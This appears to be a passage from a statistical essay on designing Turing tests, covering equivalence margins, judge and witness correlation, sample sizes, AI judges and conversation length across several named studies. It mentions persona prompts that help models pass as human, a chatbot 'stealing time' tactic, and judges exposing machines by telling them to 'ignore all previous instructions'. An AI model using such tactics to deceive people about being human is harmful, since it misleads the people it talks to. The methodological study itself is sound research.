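A machine can also pass this check without doing significantly better than ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966. Among Prolific participants, GPT-4.5 without a persona had a win rate of 42%, which was not significantly below 50%. ELIZA's win rate of 27% was significantly below 50%, but the difference between the two machines was not significant (p = 0.06). Showing that GPT-4.5 without a persona falls between ELIZA and a human would require a larger sample.

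A better check would use a machine whose true win rate is close to the edge of the margin, say 40%. If the test reliably detected that machine's shortfall, a null result for another machine would be much stronger evidence that judges cannot tell it from a human. But finding such a machine and measuring its rate accurately would take many games, and with that many games the organiser could run an equivalence test instead.

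Jones and Bergen's other reply is to test superiority. They know of nobody who has proposed it as a requirement for passing, but they say it tests the models more strongly and gives a more robust statistical result. This fully solves the problem for GPT-4.5 with the persona, and for Llama on Prolific, because superiority doesn't depend on a null result. It doesn't help with Llama's result among the undergraduates, which is supported only by the ELIZA check. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that GPT-5 won 59% and Llama 56% in a later replication with 15-minute games.

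### Two small tests that GPT-4 models failed

In Restrepo Echavarría's test, nine of ten judges identified ChatGPT-4. The judges were five teachers and five undergraduates. Each held two consecutive WhatsApp conversations, one with a person and one with the model.

Besides correcting the p-value, Giunti objects that ten trials are too few for a robust conclusion and that the systematic test used only one prompt. Language models behave very differently depending on the prompt, so a failure might be due to the prompt rather than the model. Giunti also calculates that, even at the more lenient 5% significance level, the result is consistent with a degree of humanness for ChatGPT-4 (its win rate divided by 50%) anywhere from 2% to 88%.

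Jones and Bergen's results support the objection about prompts. Across both populations, the same GPT-4.5 won about 36% of its games without a persona and 73% with one. The objection about sample size is right that a small test gives a poor estimate of how far the model fell short. But nine correct answers in ten are significant evidence against equality at the 5% level, because even a small test can detect a large failure.

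If one more judge in the same trials had been wrong, ChatGPT-4 would have won two of its ten games, which is not significantly below 50% (p = 0.11). An organiser using the weak rule could then have announced a pass, even though 80% of the judges had identified the machine.

*The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) reports a more careful test, run at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. The researchers preregistered it, set no time limit, and excluded people from the computer science and philosophy departments from the games with the machine. Following Copeland's reading of Turing, they compared games in which GPT-4-Turbo and a human each tried to convince the judge that they were the human with games in which a man and a woman played Turing's original game.

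After exclusions, there were 37 games of each kind, each with a different judge. GPT-4-Turbo fooled one judge, while the men fooled 21. This is overwhelming evidence that the model failed, whether the standard is 50% or the men's success rate. The 95% Wilson interval for the model's true success rate is 0.5% to 14%.

Temtsin and colleagues say that this contradicts earlier claims that GPT models pass the test, but the studies used different models, judges and prompts. Temtsin and colleagues' prompt asked for formal answers of up to two sentences, while Jones and Bergen's persona used slang. Giunti's objection to relying on one prompt applies here too. GPT-4-Turbo failed with this prompt, but we don't know how well it could have done with another.

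In the games between a man and a woman, Temtsin and colleagues found that judges were right 43% of the time, which did not differ significantly from 50% (p = 0.41). They suggest that organisers of future tests could therefore skip these games and use 50% as the standard, saving considerable time and effort.

With 37 games, however, the 90% interval for the judges' accuracy runs from 31% to 57%. If the true figure were 31%, a machine would have to fool 69% of judges to match the men, and a 50% standard would be much easier to meet. Showing that the two standards agree within 10 points would take about 214 games between a man and a woman. An organiser can still use 50% in a forced choice between a machine and a human, because it follows from the symmetry of the choice and doesn't depend on how well men imitate women.

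### BEAGLE's equivalence test

The BEAGLE study is a rare example of a Turing-style test with an explicit equivalence margin. In it, 71 people tried to tell recordings of real students' coding from simulated ones, and 450 of their 852 verdicts (52.8%) were right. Wang and colleagues first report that this was not significantly better than chance (p = 0.053). They then run two one-sided tests, aiming to show equivalence "rather than merely failing to reject a difference".

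They tested d′, which measures how well judges can tell the two apart, because the participants leaned towards answering "real". Their margin was 0.3 on either side of zero, which they describe as a negligible effect size. An unbiased judge with a d′ of 0.3 would be right about 56% of the time when judging one recording at a time and about 58% in a forced choice between two, where the margin would therefore be about 8 points on either side of chance.

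The estimated d′ was 0.145 before rounding, with a standard error of 0.087. The two tests are

(0.145 + 0.3)/0.087 ≈ 5.1

(0.3 − 0.145)/0.087 ≈ 1.8

Both exceed 1.645, so the study establishes equivalence within the margin, with an overall p-value of 0.038. This result is better evidence than the p-value of 0.053 for accuracy, because it puts an upper limit on how well the participants could tell the recordings apart.

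The 90% interval for d′ runs from just above 0 to 0.29, which barely fits inside the margin. With a margin of 0.2, the test would have failed. The interval also lies entirely above 0, which suggests that participants may have had a slight ability to recognise the simulated recordings. Any difference they could detect was probably smaller than a d′ of 0.3, but this is a weaker claim than Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the recordings are "perceptually indistinguishable" from real ones.

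The formula gives a standard error of 0.087 if all 852 verdicts are independent, but each participant contributed twelve. If verdicts from the same person tend to be similar, the true standard error is larger, and an increase of only 9% would have made the equivalence test fail.

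## How many judges, and how many conversations each

Some people are better judges than others, so two verdicts by the same person are more likely to be both right or both wrong than two verdicts by different people. In the BEAGLE study, each person gave twelve verdicts, and a correlation of less than 0.02 between verdicts by the same person would have been enough to make the equivalence test fail. An organiser therefore has to decide both how many conversations to hold and how to divide them among judges.

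### Why 300 verdicts from ten judges are worth less

Suppose ten judges each talk to the same machine 30 times. If some judges always take it for a human and the others never do, each judge gives the same verdict all 30 times, and the 300 verdicts contain no more information than ten. If the machine has the same chance of fooling every judge, the 300 verdicts are as informative as 300 from different people. Real judges fall somewhere between these two cases.

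Let pᵢ be the chance that the machine fools judge i. Across the population of judges, pᵢ has an average of p, the true rate, and a variance of σ². Score the verdicts 1 or 0, as before. The chance that the machine fools the same judge in both of two conversations is pᵢ², which averages p² + σ² over all judges. For two different judges, the chance is p². Two verdicts by one judge therefore have a covariance of σ², and dividing this by the variance of a single verdict gives their correlation:

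ρ = σ² / [p(1 − p)]

If the true rate is 50%, a correlation of 0.1 means that the judges' personal rates have a standard deviation of about 16 points. Correlations of 0.05 and 0.2 correspond to 11 and 22 points. Differences between groups of judges can account for part of this variation. Llama with the persona won 45% of its games with undergraduates and 65% with Prolific workers, so in a panel drawn equally from both, that gap alone would create a correlation of 0.04.

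The variance of the total of m verdicts by one judge is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

mp(1 − p) + m(m − 1)ρp(1 − p) = mp(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Without correlation, the variance would be mp(1 − p). The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*, which is how many times as many verdicts the organiser needs when judges give more than one each. It equals 1 when each judge gives one verdict. Dividing the number of verdicts by the design effect gives the number of independent verdicts that would be equally precise. The table gives this number for four ways of collecting 300 verdicts.

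| Judges | Conversations each | Worth at ρ = 0.05 | Worth at ρ = 0.1 | Worth at ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 60 | 5 | 250 | 214 | 167 |
| 30 | 10 | 207 | 158 | 107 |
| 10 | 30 | 122 | 77 | 44 |

Extra conversations can't make up for a shortage of judges. If k judges each hold m conversations, and verdicts from the same judge have correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent verdicts is km/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. This approaches k/ρ as m grows, so at a correlation of 0.1, ten judges can never provide the equivalent of more than 100 independent verdicts. Doubling their conversations from 30 to 60 each raises the equivalent number from 77 to 87, while recruiting ten more judges for 30 conversations each raises it to 154.

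With only ten judges, the estimate of how much judges differ is also poor, so the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 1.96 to about 2.26. If the observed rate is 50%, the interval extends about 13 percentage points either side, compared with about 6 for 300 judges who give one verdict each.

In a forced choice, repeated conversations with the same judge do no harm if the machine is truly indistinguishable from a human and the organiser assigns the positions at random. Every judge then has a 50% chance of picking the machine, so σ² and ρ are both zero. But the organiser can't assume the machine is indistinguishable when planning the test, because that is what the test is meant to establish.

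Verdicts on the same conversation are likely to be even more alike than verdicts on different ones. In their Finnish test, Segersven and Henttonen collected 178 assessments from 36 games, about five per game. If assessments within a game have a correlation of 0.5, all 178 provide only about as much evidence as 60 independent ones. The extra assessments in each game help show which questions worked, but they add little evidence about whether the model passed.

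An organiser who tests several machines can use each judge repeatedly without losing precision for any single machine, as long as no judge meets the same machine twice. The Royal Society contest and Jones and Bergen's three-party study both did this, so repeated judging didn't affect Eugene's score or GPT-4.5's.

### Hidden humans, sessions and prompts

Judges are not the only people in a Turing test who differ. A dull or eccentric human witness can change the verdicts of everyone who meets them, so verdicts that share a witness are correlated too. If no two verdicts share both a judge and a witness, the design effect becomes

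1 + (m − 1)ρ + (w − 1)ρ_w

where w is the number of games each human witness plays and ρ_w is the correlation between verdicts from games with the same witness. Suppose 300 judges have one conversation each, but the organiser has only three human witnesses, who play 100 games each. With ρ_w at 0.05, the design effect is 5.95, and the 300 verdicts are worth 50. With 60 witnesses who play five games each, they are worth 250.

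At the Royal Society, the five judges in a session shared the same five hidden humans, the same room and the same time of day, so their verdicts may not have been independent. If Eugene's verdicts within a session had a correlation of 0.05, his 30 verdicts would carry as much information as 25 independent ones. Warwick and Shah date Eugene's conversations with Judges 2 and 3 to the afternoon of 6 June and his other eight successes to 7 June, which fits judges being numbered in session order. If they were, Eugene fooled 2, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2 judges in the six sessions. Independent verdicts would usually be spread less evenly, so there is no sign that judges in some sessions were easier to fool than in others, although six sessions are too few to rule it out.

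In some tests, participants are both judges and witnesses. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, put 17 humans and 19 language models into online chat rooms of four. After three minutes, everyone in the room, human or machine, had to name the humans without knowing how many there were. Di Maio and colleagues report that participants still sometimes mistook current models for humans, and want people to return repeatedly so that the test can track models over time.

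Verdicts in such a test may not be independent, because they can share a judge, a witness or a room. A lively conversation, for example, may make everyone in it seem human. Repeat visits only add more verdicts from the same people. If verdicts from the same judge have a correlation of 0.1, 17 human judges can provide at most as much information as 170 independent verdicts, however many conversations each judge has. Establishing equivalence within 10 points with 80% power takes 214.

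The texts in a reading test are a sample too. In *TURING*, Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues gave 214 people a selection from 500 texts in ten genres, half of them by humans, and asked whether each text came from a human or a language model. After screening out poor-quality answers, they had 7,943 verdicts, an average of 37 per person and 16 per text. About 59% were correct. If verdicts by the same person had a correlation of 0.05, and so did verdicts on the same text, the design effect would be about 3.5, and the 95% interval would extend 2 points either side instead of 1. Accuracy also depended on the genre and on the model that wrote the text, so a different mix of texts could move the average by more than 2 points.

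Whether the choice of prompt adds sampling error depends on what the organiser claims. If the claim is only that GPT-4.5 passes with one particular persona prompt, that prompt is a fixed part of the machine and adds no sampling error. If the claim is about GPT-4.5 in general, each prompt is one draw from all the prompts people might use, and extra judges can't compensate for testing only one or two. In Jones and Bergen's study, GPT-4.5's win rate differed by 37 points between two prompts.

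Statisticians usually analyse such data with a *mixed model*, which separates the average result from the variation among judges, witnesses and other sources. For a two-party test, a mixed model can extend the signal detection formulas. Let P be the chance that judge i calls witness j human, and let x be ½ if the witness is human and −½ if it is a machine. Then

z(P) = (d′ + aᵢ)x − (c + bᵢ) + vⱼ

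Here d′ and c are the averages for all judges, aᵢ and bᵢ are how far judge i's ability and leaning differ from those averages, and vⱼ is how humanlike witness j seems compared with other witnesses of the same kind. The terms aᵢ, bᵢ and vⱼ are *random effects*, which the model treats as draws from bell curves whose widths it estimates. The effects of judges and witnesses are *crossed* if each judge meets several witnesses and each witness meets several judges. An organiser can add similar terms for sessions and prompts.

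Leaving out a source of variation usually makes the standard error too small, but including it helps only if the test sampled it often enough. At Guwahati, for example, only one human witness typed the replies, so the data can't be used to estimate how much human witnesses vary.

The formula also shows why each judge in a two-party test should meet both humans and machines. Much of a judge's leaning toward one verdict then cancels out when the results for humans and machines are compared. This can't happen if each judge meets only one kind of witness, as in the 2024 test of GPT-4.

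### A design from claim to numbers

Suppose an organiser wants to show that a machine with a fixed prompt has a true win rate between 40% and 60% in a forced-choice test. If the true rate is 50% and the verdicts are independent, the organiser needs 214 verdicts for 80% power. Each judge will have five conversations with the machine, which will be paired with a different human each time.

At a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4. Multiplying 214 by 1.4 gives 300 conversations, which takes 60 judges with five conversations each. The table gives the number of judges needed, with total conversations in brackets.

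| Conversations per judge | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 214 (214) | 214 (214) | 214 (214) |
| 5 | 52 (260) | 60 (300) | 78 (390) |
| 10 | 32 (320) | 41 (410) | 60 (600) |
| 30 | 18 (540) | 28 (840) | 49 (1,470) |
| No limit | at least 11 | at least 22 | at least 43 |

Five conversations per judge is a reasonable compromise. It reduces the number of judges by about two-thirds or more, while the number of conversations rises by between a fifth and four-fifths. The best number depends on costs. If recruiting and briefing a judge costs R times as much as one conversation, the total is lowest when each judge has about

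m = √[R(1 − ρ)/ρ]

conversations. For a correlation of 0.1 and a judge who costs as much to recruit as three conversations, that is about five. At a correlation of 0.2, it is between three and four.

These figures assume that the human witnesses add no correlation. If each witness also plays five games and ρ_w is 0.05, the design effect at ρ = 0.1 rises to 1.6, and the test needs 69 judges, 69 human witnesses and 345 conversations. With only ten human witnesses, no number of judges would be enough, because the verdicts would carry at most as much information as 10/0.05 = 200 independent verdicts, which is fewer than the test needs.

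The organiser also has to allow for unusable data. Kalashnikova and colleagues lost 13% of their verdicts to quality screening. At that rate, the organiser should recruit about 70 judges to end up with 60.

A pilot study should estimate the correlations for judges and for human witnesses, the share of conversations that fail or have to be excluded and, in a two-party test, the human rate. The correlations are harder to estimate than the share of exclusions. If the true correlation is 0.1, the estimate from a pilot with 20 judges and five conversations each will typically be off by about 0.09, which is too imprecise to distinguish a harmless correlation from a serious one. Even with 100 judges, the typical error is about 0.04.

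Planning for a correlation of 0.2 is therefore safer than trusting a small pilot. Alternatively, the organiser can commit beforehand to recruiting judges until the standard error falls to the required size, here about 3.4 points, without looking at the win rate. The standard error is the standard deviation of the judges' individual win rates divided by the square root of the number of judges. This calculation accounts for the correlation within judges without estimating it, but the variation among human witnesses still needs a mixed model.

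### Whom the judges represent

A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in which judges are drawn from a population, not for drawing them from the wrong population. Suppose a machine fools 50% of non-experts and 20% of experts. If 2% of the public are experts, the true rate for the public is about 49%, but a panel split equally between experts and non-experts will average 35%, however large it is.

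Warwick and Shah tried to match Turing's "average interrogator" by inviting judges of different ages and backgrounds, and wrote that it would be interesting to see how the machines did against experts only. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, argues that the average interrogator is a mathematical abstraction rather than a typical individual, which the organiser gets by averaging the verdicts of many different judges. On that reading, a contest needs judges who vary as the population does, rather than 30 typical people.

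The two readings can give different results. Suppose the machine fools a judge in the middle of the population 30% of the time, and judges' leanings vary widely, with a standard deviation of 1 on the z scale. The average rate across all judges is then about 36%, because rates can rise further above 30% than fall below it. A mixed model's main estimate describes the judge in the middle, so an organiser who wants the population's fooling rate has to average over the judges afterwards.

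Kabbach also doubts that a Turing test can measure what seems human to people in general, because judges go by what feels normal to them, which depends on their time and culture. An organiser's claim should therefore name the population it covers, such as "Finnish speakers" or "American undergraduates".

The evidence on which judges do better is mixed. In Jones and Bergen's three-party study, participants' accuracy had no consistent relationship with their age, frequency of chatbot use or self-reported knowledge of language models, according to *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026). A much larger study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026), did find an effect of expertise. According to its preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, 33 AI experts recognised machine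 answers more often than other judges did, but were no better at recognising human ones. Working in AI may teach people more than heavy use of chatbots does, and people who rate their own knowledge highly may be wrong about it.

Zhang and colleagues worried that online workers would be poor judges, so they repeated the tests in their laboratory. The results were similar for picture captions and word associations, but laboratory judges were slightly more accurate with conversations. Gender and education made no significant difference. Telling judges during a practice phase whether they had been right helped only slightly, and the improvement was not significant.

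Inattentive judges are a particular danger in an equivalence test, because random clicking moves the win rate towards 50%. This hides a machine's shortfall and can make it appear to match a human. If attentive judges pick a machine as the human 36% of the time and a third of the panel clicks at random, its win rate rises to about 41%, which is within a 10-point margin of 50%. Paying judges for correct answers, as Rahimov and colleagues did, is one remedy.

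Studies can also screen out inattentive judges. For the conversation task, Zhang and colleagues kept only judges who could name the general topic of at least 15 out of 20 conversations. They also mixed in obviously artificial answers, which judges identified more than 75% of the time. But screening changes who the judges are. The workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk had each completed at least 1,000 approved tasks, and all the judges were native English speakers. The results therefore describe careful readers, and people scrolling through messages at home may be easier to fool.

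### What 72,191 tests can settle

Zhang and colleagues collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on three language and three vision tasks. They ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. In the conversation task, 504 people read fragments of finished conversations and said whether each speaker was human or a machine. They called human speakers human 66% of the time and machines human 53% of the time, which gives a d′ of 0.34 and an accuracy of about 57%.

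These percentages come from 11,265 responses, about 22 per judge, on fragments of about 510 conversations. Even with a correlation of 0.2 for judges and 0.05 for conversations, the responses would be equivalent to almost 1,800 independent ones, and the 90% interval for accuracy would run from about 55% to 59%. The whole interval is above 50% but within 10 points of it, so the judges could tell humans from machines, but not well. A test with 30 verdicts could not have established either result.

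With a large sample, researchers can also compare subsets of the data. Judges were right 60% of the time about conversations on technology, but 53% of the time about those on music. When two copies of Blenderbot, a chatbot made by Meta, talked to each other, judges called them human 67% of the time, compared with 64% for people talking to people. When Blenderbot talked to a person, the figure dropped to 49%, perhaps because judges could compare it with a human in the same conversation.

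A large sample doesn't make a test with readers equivalent to a live test, because readers can't ask the question that would expose the machine. Thousands of verdicts from readers had suggested that machines were close to passing as human. But Zhang and colleagues also ran a live test, in which judges asked their own questions and compared the answers of a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo, and these judges were right every time. The live judges also had other clues, such as refusals to answer certain questions and differences in typing speed.

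A follow-up used a version of Meta's Llama 3 without safeguards, and its judges were no longer always right. If trials by the same judge had a correlation of 0.1, its 188 trials from only 28 judges would provide about as much information as 120 independent trials. That is enough to detect a large failure but not to establish equivalence within 10 points.

The choice of machines also limits the conclusions. Most of the conversations involved Blenderbot, versions of GPT-3 or an early ChatGPT, all several generations old by the time the study appeared. Zhang and colleagues measured precisely how well those systems imitated people, but testing a current model would require a new set of verdicts.

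### Replacing people with AI judges

An organiser who can't afford 300 human verdicts might get the rest from language models, which are cheap and don't get tired. The models would have to be fooled by the same machines as people, and about as often, so being more accurate than people would be as much of a problem as being less accurate.

Hager and colleagues tested this with a benchmark of 557 pairs of conversation transcripts from Jones and Bergen's three-party study. For each pair, a judge has to say which of two witnesses is human. The original human judges were right in 54.6% of the pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 77.9%, GPT-5.5 reached 75.9%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, reached 89.4%. Weaker models did worse than people, and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 39.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The same machines' overall win rate would have ranged from 11% to 60%, depending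 on the AI judge.

The next table turns the accuracies into win rates, the share of pairs in which the judge took the machine for the human.

| Judge | Machines without a persona | Machines with a persona |
|---|---|---|
| People in the live test | 31% | 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 41% |

The persona made machines much more convincing to both people and the two models. But people picked the machines with a persona as human more often than they picked the actual humans, while both models picked them less often. An organiser who used Opus instead of people would have wrongly reported that these machines were less convincing than the humans. Collecting more verdicts from Opus would have made the result more precise without correcting the error.

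AI judges don't always agree with people about which machine is the best imitator. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate human sentences from machine ones. The classifier detected Blenderbot most easily, while human judges found it the hardest to detect. GPTZero, which detects statistical patterns typical of language models, recognised ELIZA only 59% of the time, while Opus and GPT-5.5 recognised it every time.

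In speech tests, AI judges have been less accurate than people. The nine models in *Human or Machine?* averaged 45% accuracy on recorded dialogues, compared with 73% for human judges, and the best model reached 63%.

A more recent result looks even worse for AI judges. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, reports that seven chatbots identified three AI participants in 98 tests. If every test included an AI participant, they detected 3%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 1% to 9% if the verdicts were independent. But if verdicts from the same judge have a correlation of 0.2, seven judges can't provide more information than 35 independent verdicts, however many tests they judge.

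A score that low also suggests that the chatbots were strongly biased towards answering "human", because random guessing would have identified about half of the AI participants. Such a bias can't affect a forced choice like Hager and colleagues' benchmark, which may be why the two results seem to conflict. To separate the seven chatbots' ability from their bias, we would also need to know how often they judged human participants to be human.

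An AI model also counts as only one judge, because asking Opus about the same transcript 100 times mostly gives the same verdict. Different models may make the same errors because they were trained on similar text. The best models in Hager and colleagues' benchmark were also newer than the machines they judged, and may have been trained on those machines' writing. They might judge machines of their own generation less accurately.

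AI verdicts can still reduce the number of human verdicts needed if the organiser uses them to correct the human average instead of replacing human judges. People judge a random sample of the transcripts, and an AI model judges all of them. The organiser then adjusts the human average for any difference between the AI's average on the sample and its average on the full set. If human and AI verdicts on the same transcript have a correlation of r, and the full set is very large, the number of human verdicts needed falls by a fraction r². A correlation of 0.3 would reduce 214 verdicts to 195, and a correlation of 0.7 would reduce them to 109. This method helps mainly in tests where people read finished conversations, because in a live test a person has to hold each conversation anyway.

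## How long each conversation must be

Conversation length changes the rate at which a machine fools judges, because a judge who has asked forty questions has more evidence than one who has asked four. Collecting more verdicts only makes the estimate for a given length more precise. Suppose a machine fools 40% of judges after five minutes and 10% after an hour. An organiser who runs 10,000 five-minute games will measure the five-minute rate to within about one percentage point but won't learn the one-hour rate.

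### Five minutes at the Royal Society

Warwick and Shah limited the 2014 games to five minutes because Turing had mentioned that figure, though they accept that a longer test might be stronger. Five minutes allowed only a few replies. In the transcripts of Eugene's ten successes, Eugene sent four to nine replies per game, 5.8 on average, while the humans, who had to type, sent two to six, 3.8 on average. Judge 30 waited almost a minute for the human's first reply, received only one more, and judged him to be a machine.

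Short games also make repetition harder to notice. In all ten games, Eugene asked where the judge came from, and it asked about the judge's home or job in 17 of its 58 replies. A judge who saw each question once couldn't know that it was a stock line. In half an hour, the program would probably have had to repeat itself. The other twenty games may have gone differently, since Warwick and Shah say that Eugene often did worse when the judge dominated the conversation.

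A time limit also gives the witness some control over how many questions the judge can ask. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) warns of a "stealing time" strategy, in which a chatbot writes long answers to leave less time for questions. An organiser can prevent this by fixing the number of exchanges instead of the number of minutes.

### Why d′ might grow with the square root of length

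A simple model shows what extra exchanges could be worth. Suppose each exchange, meaning one question and its reply, gives the judge one independent clue about the witness. Clues from humans and from the machine follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the human average is higher by δ. The judge adds up the clues from k exchanges. The gap between the average totals is then kδ. Variances of independent clues add up, so the standard deviation of each total is √k, and

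d′ = kδ/√k = δ√k

Quadrupling the number of exchanges therefore doubles d′, the measure of how well judges can tell machine from human. In a forced choice, the judge compares two totals, each with its own error, and picks the human with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x.

For example, a machine with a win rate of 40% after four exchanges with each witness has a d′ of 0.36, so δ is 0.18. The table applies the model to this machine for conversations of other lengths. The fourth column gives the number of verdicts needed to show that the win rate is below 50%, with 80% power and a one-sided test at the 5% level.

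| Exchanges with each witness | d′ | Win rate | Verdicts needed | Exchanges with the machine in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 45% | 607 | 607 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 40% | 153 | 612 |
| 12 | 0.62 | 33% | 52 | 624 |
| 36 | 1.07 | 22% | 19 | 684 |

If the only question is whether judges can tell the machine from a human at all, the total conversation time needed hardly changes with the length of each conversation. An organiser can use many short conversations or a few long ones, and the long ones require fewer judges.

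A claim that a machine matches humans, however, holds only for the conversation length tested. After four exchanges, this machine is exactly at the edge of a 10-point margin around 50%, but after twelve it is 17 points short.

The model is optimistic about long conversations, because real clues overlap. A judge who has asked three questions about the weather learns little from a fourth. If any two clues have a correlation of r, then

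d′ = δ√{k/[1 + (k − 1)r]}

which never exceeds δ/√r. With r at 0.1, a machine that wins 40% of games after four exchanges would still win 37% after twelve and 34% after 36, and no conversation would bring it below 32%. The formula is the same as for repeated verdicts by one judge, and the remedy is similar: judges should change the subject.

Evasion also slows the judge down. If the machine dodges half the questions and the dodges reveal nothing, the judge needs twice as many exchanges to reach the same d′. But constant dodging can itself become a clue, so later dodges may be more informative than early ones. Fatigue can make later exchanges less useful, because a tired judge may stop weighing new clues or forget old ones.

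Some questions also help judges far more than others. Jones and Bergen found that judges were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Asking about the weather was among the least effective strategies. The questions themselves may not explain the difference, since better judges may have chosen the more effective ones.

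### Shieber's interactive proof

The square-root model concerns how quickly judges can expose a machine, while Shieber considers what a machine's success can show about its general ability to converse. He is answering the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every message in every possible conversation of up to an hour. Such a machine would pass any one-hour test by looking up its answers, so Block concluded that passing doesn't demonstrate intelligence.

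In his reply, Shieber uses the idea of an *interactive proof* from computer science. A verifier sends a prover random challenges that the prover can answer reliably only if its claim is true. A bluffing prover with an even chance of passing each round has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten in a row. The verifier can make the chance of error as small as desired by adding rounds, but never gets a logical proof.

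To apply this to conversation, Shieber says that a machine has a general capacity if it would respond sensibly to more than half of all possible sequences of questions. The judge draws k sequences at random and accepts the machine if it responds sensibly to at least 75% of them. The chance of accepting a machine that lacks the capacity is then at most

e^(−k/16)

The bound on the chance of error is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. For 300, Shieber gives 1 in 10 billion, but his formula gives about 1 in 140 million. The bound greatly overstates the chance of error, which exact binomial probabilities put below 0.3% with only 30 sequences.

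The number of sequences thus limits the chance that the machine was lucky. Long sequences also rule out Block's machine, because the storage needed to memorise every possible conversation grows exponentially with length. Shieber generously estimates that the universe could hold 10²⁰⁰ bits. English carries about one bit per character, so questions totalling about 670 characters, or 140 words, would have too many possible versions to store. Speaking them at a normal rate takes less than a minute.

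Typing is slower, and in the ten published games of 2014 no judge typed more than about 80 words to Eugene, so a machine the size of the universe could in theory have memorised its replies. For a machine with 10¹⁵ bits (125 terabytes) of storage, the same calculation gives a limit of about 50 characters, or ten words. Five minutes is therefore more than enough to rule out complete memorisation by any machine that could enter a contest.

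The harder assumption to meet is that the judge draws the sequences uniformly and independently from everything a person could ask, which real judges don't do. Jones and Bergen found small talk in 61% of their five-minute games, and a program with good stock answers to small talk can do well with such judges without any general capacity. Shieber points out that judges who build on earlier answers could expose a machine faster than random questions would, but only if they look for gaps in its abilities.

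The witness also has to answer alone. Shieber gives a six-line program that relays every message between two judges, so each is unknowingly talking to a person. The program would pass both tests without understanding anything. Even if all the assumptions hold, Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's objection, and leaves open whether another argument shows that passing is not enough for intelligence.

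### Live tests from two minutes to fifteen

The shortest of the well-known live tests is *Human or Not?*, an online game described by Jannai and colleagues in 2023, in which players chatted for two minutes. Temtsin and colleagues put the total at more than 10 million conversations. If these were independent, the sampling error would be a few hundredths of a percentage point, but the result would still apply only to two-minute chats. Comparing the game with longer tests doesn't show the effect of length either. Its players had a d′ of 0.87, while judges in the five-minute GPT-4 test of 2024 had a d′ of 0.35. The later judges faced a different machine with a different prompt, and the extra time surely didn't make them worse.

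In Temtsin and colleagues' untimed games, judges took more than five minutes, and longer when the players were a man and a woman. The researchers suggest that short time limits may explain why other studies reported passes. This is possible, but judges gave only one wrong verdict in the games with GPT-4-Turbo, which is too few to show how accuracy depends on length. Games in the Loebner Prize contests lasted between 5 and 25 minutes, and no program won the silver medal for fooling half the judges at any length.

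The best evidence comes from Jones and Bergen's 15-minute replication of their three-party study, in which 205 people recruited through Prolific completed 396 games. No judge could stop early. The median conversation had 22 messages, compared with 8 in the five-minute games. In the 15-minute games, GPT-5 won 59% of the time and Llama 56%, both with the persona prompt, while ELIZA won 17%. These are the GPT-5 and Llama win rates that Dolan reported.

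If the three machines had equal shares of the games, each played 132. The 95% Wilson interval would then run from about 50% to 67% for GPT-5 and from 48% to 64% for Llama. Fifteen minutes was clearly too short for judges to identify either model reliably. Temtsin and colleagues object that the models' lead over the humans was smaller than in the five-minute games and might vanish in longer ones. GPT-5 has no five-minute result for comparison because it replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn.

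Llama and ELIZA did play at both lengths against Prolific judges, so they offer a rough check of the square-root model.

| Machine | Win rate, 5 minutes | Model's prediction for 15 minutes | Win rate, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 27% | 16% | 17% |
| Llama, persona | 65% | 73% | 56% |

ELIZA fits the model almost exactly, but Llama doesn't. Judges had picked Llama as the human more often than they picked the real person, so more clues of the same kind should have raised its win rate. Instead it fell from 65% to 56%, which suggests that Llama made a good first impression that later replies undermined. With 132 games, however, that fall has a p-value of about 0.14, so it could easily be chance.

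In the five-minute games, Jones and Bergen found that verdicts were slightly more accurate in longer games, but the trend was not significant (p = 0.17). Accuracy rose with length against Llama (p = 0.0125) and fell against ELIZA (p = 0.038). Judges could end a game early, and someone who recognises ELIZA after two replies has no reason to continue, so the ELIZA result probably doesn't mean that talking longer made judges worse. When judges choose the length, easy cases end up among the short games, which can hide a real improvement from longer conversations.

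An organiser who wants to measure the effect of length should therefore assign it at random. Detecting a fall in the win rate from 40% to 33%, which the model predicts if the number of exchanges triples, takes about 750 games at each length with 80% power and a two-sided test. The organiser could use fewer games by asking each judge for a provisional verdict after five minutes and a final one after fifteen, so that every judge serves as their own comparison, but judges may stick to their first answer.

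### Two studies that found no trend

In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) assigned conversation length at random, but their participants only read the conversations and did not take part in them. Each participant saw pairs of Reddit discussions, one real and one written by Llama 3 or GPT-4o, and had to pick the real one. The discussions had 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 16 comments. The 203 participants gave 1,205 verdicts, of which 61% were right. The researchers had predicted that longer discussions would be easier to judge, but found no significant trend (p = 0.36).

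They report that their sample gave 80% power but don't say for what effect size. Judging by the published standard error, the study could reliably detect a steady rise of about 12 points in accuracy between 1 and 16 comments. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 12, so a large steady improvement is unlikely, but a moderate one is quite possible.

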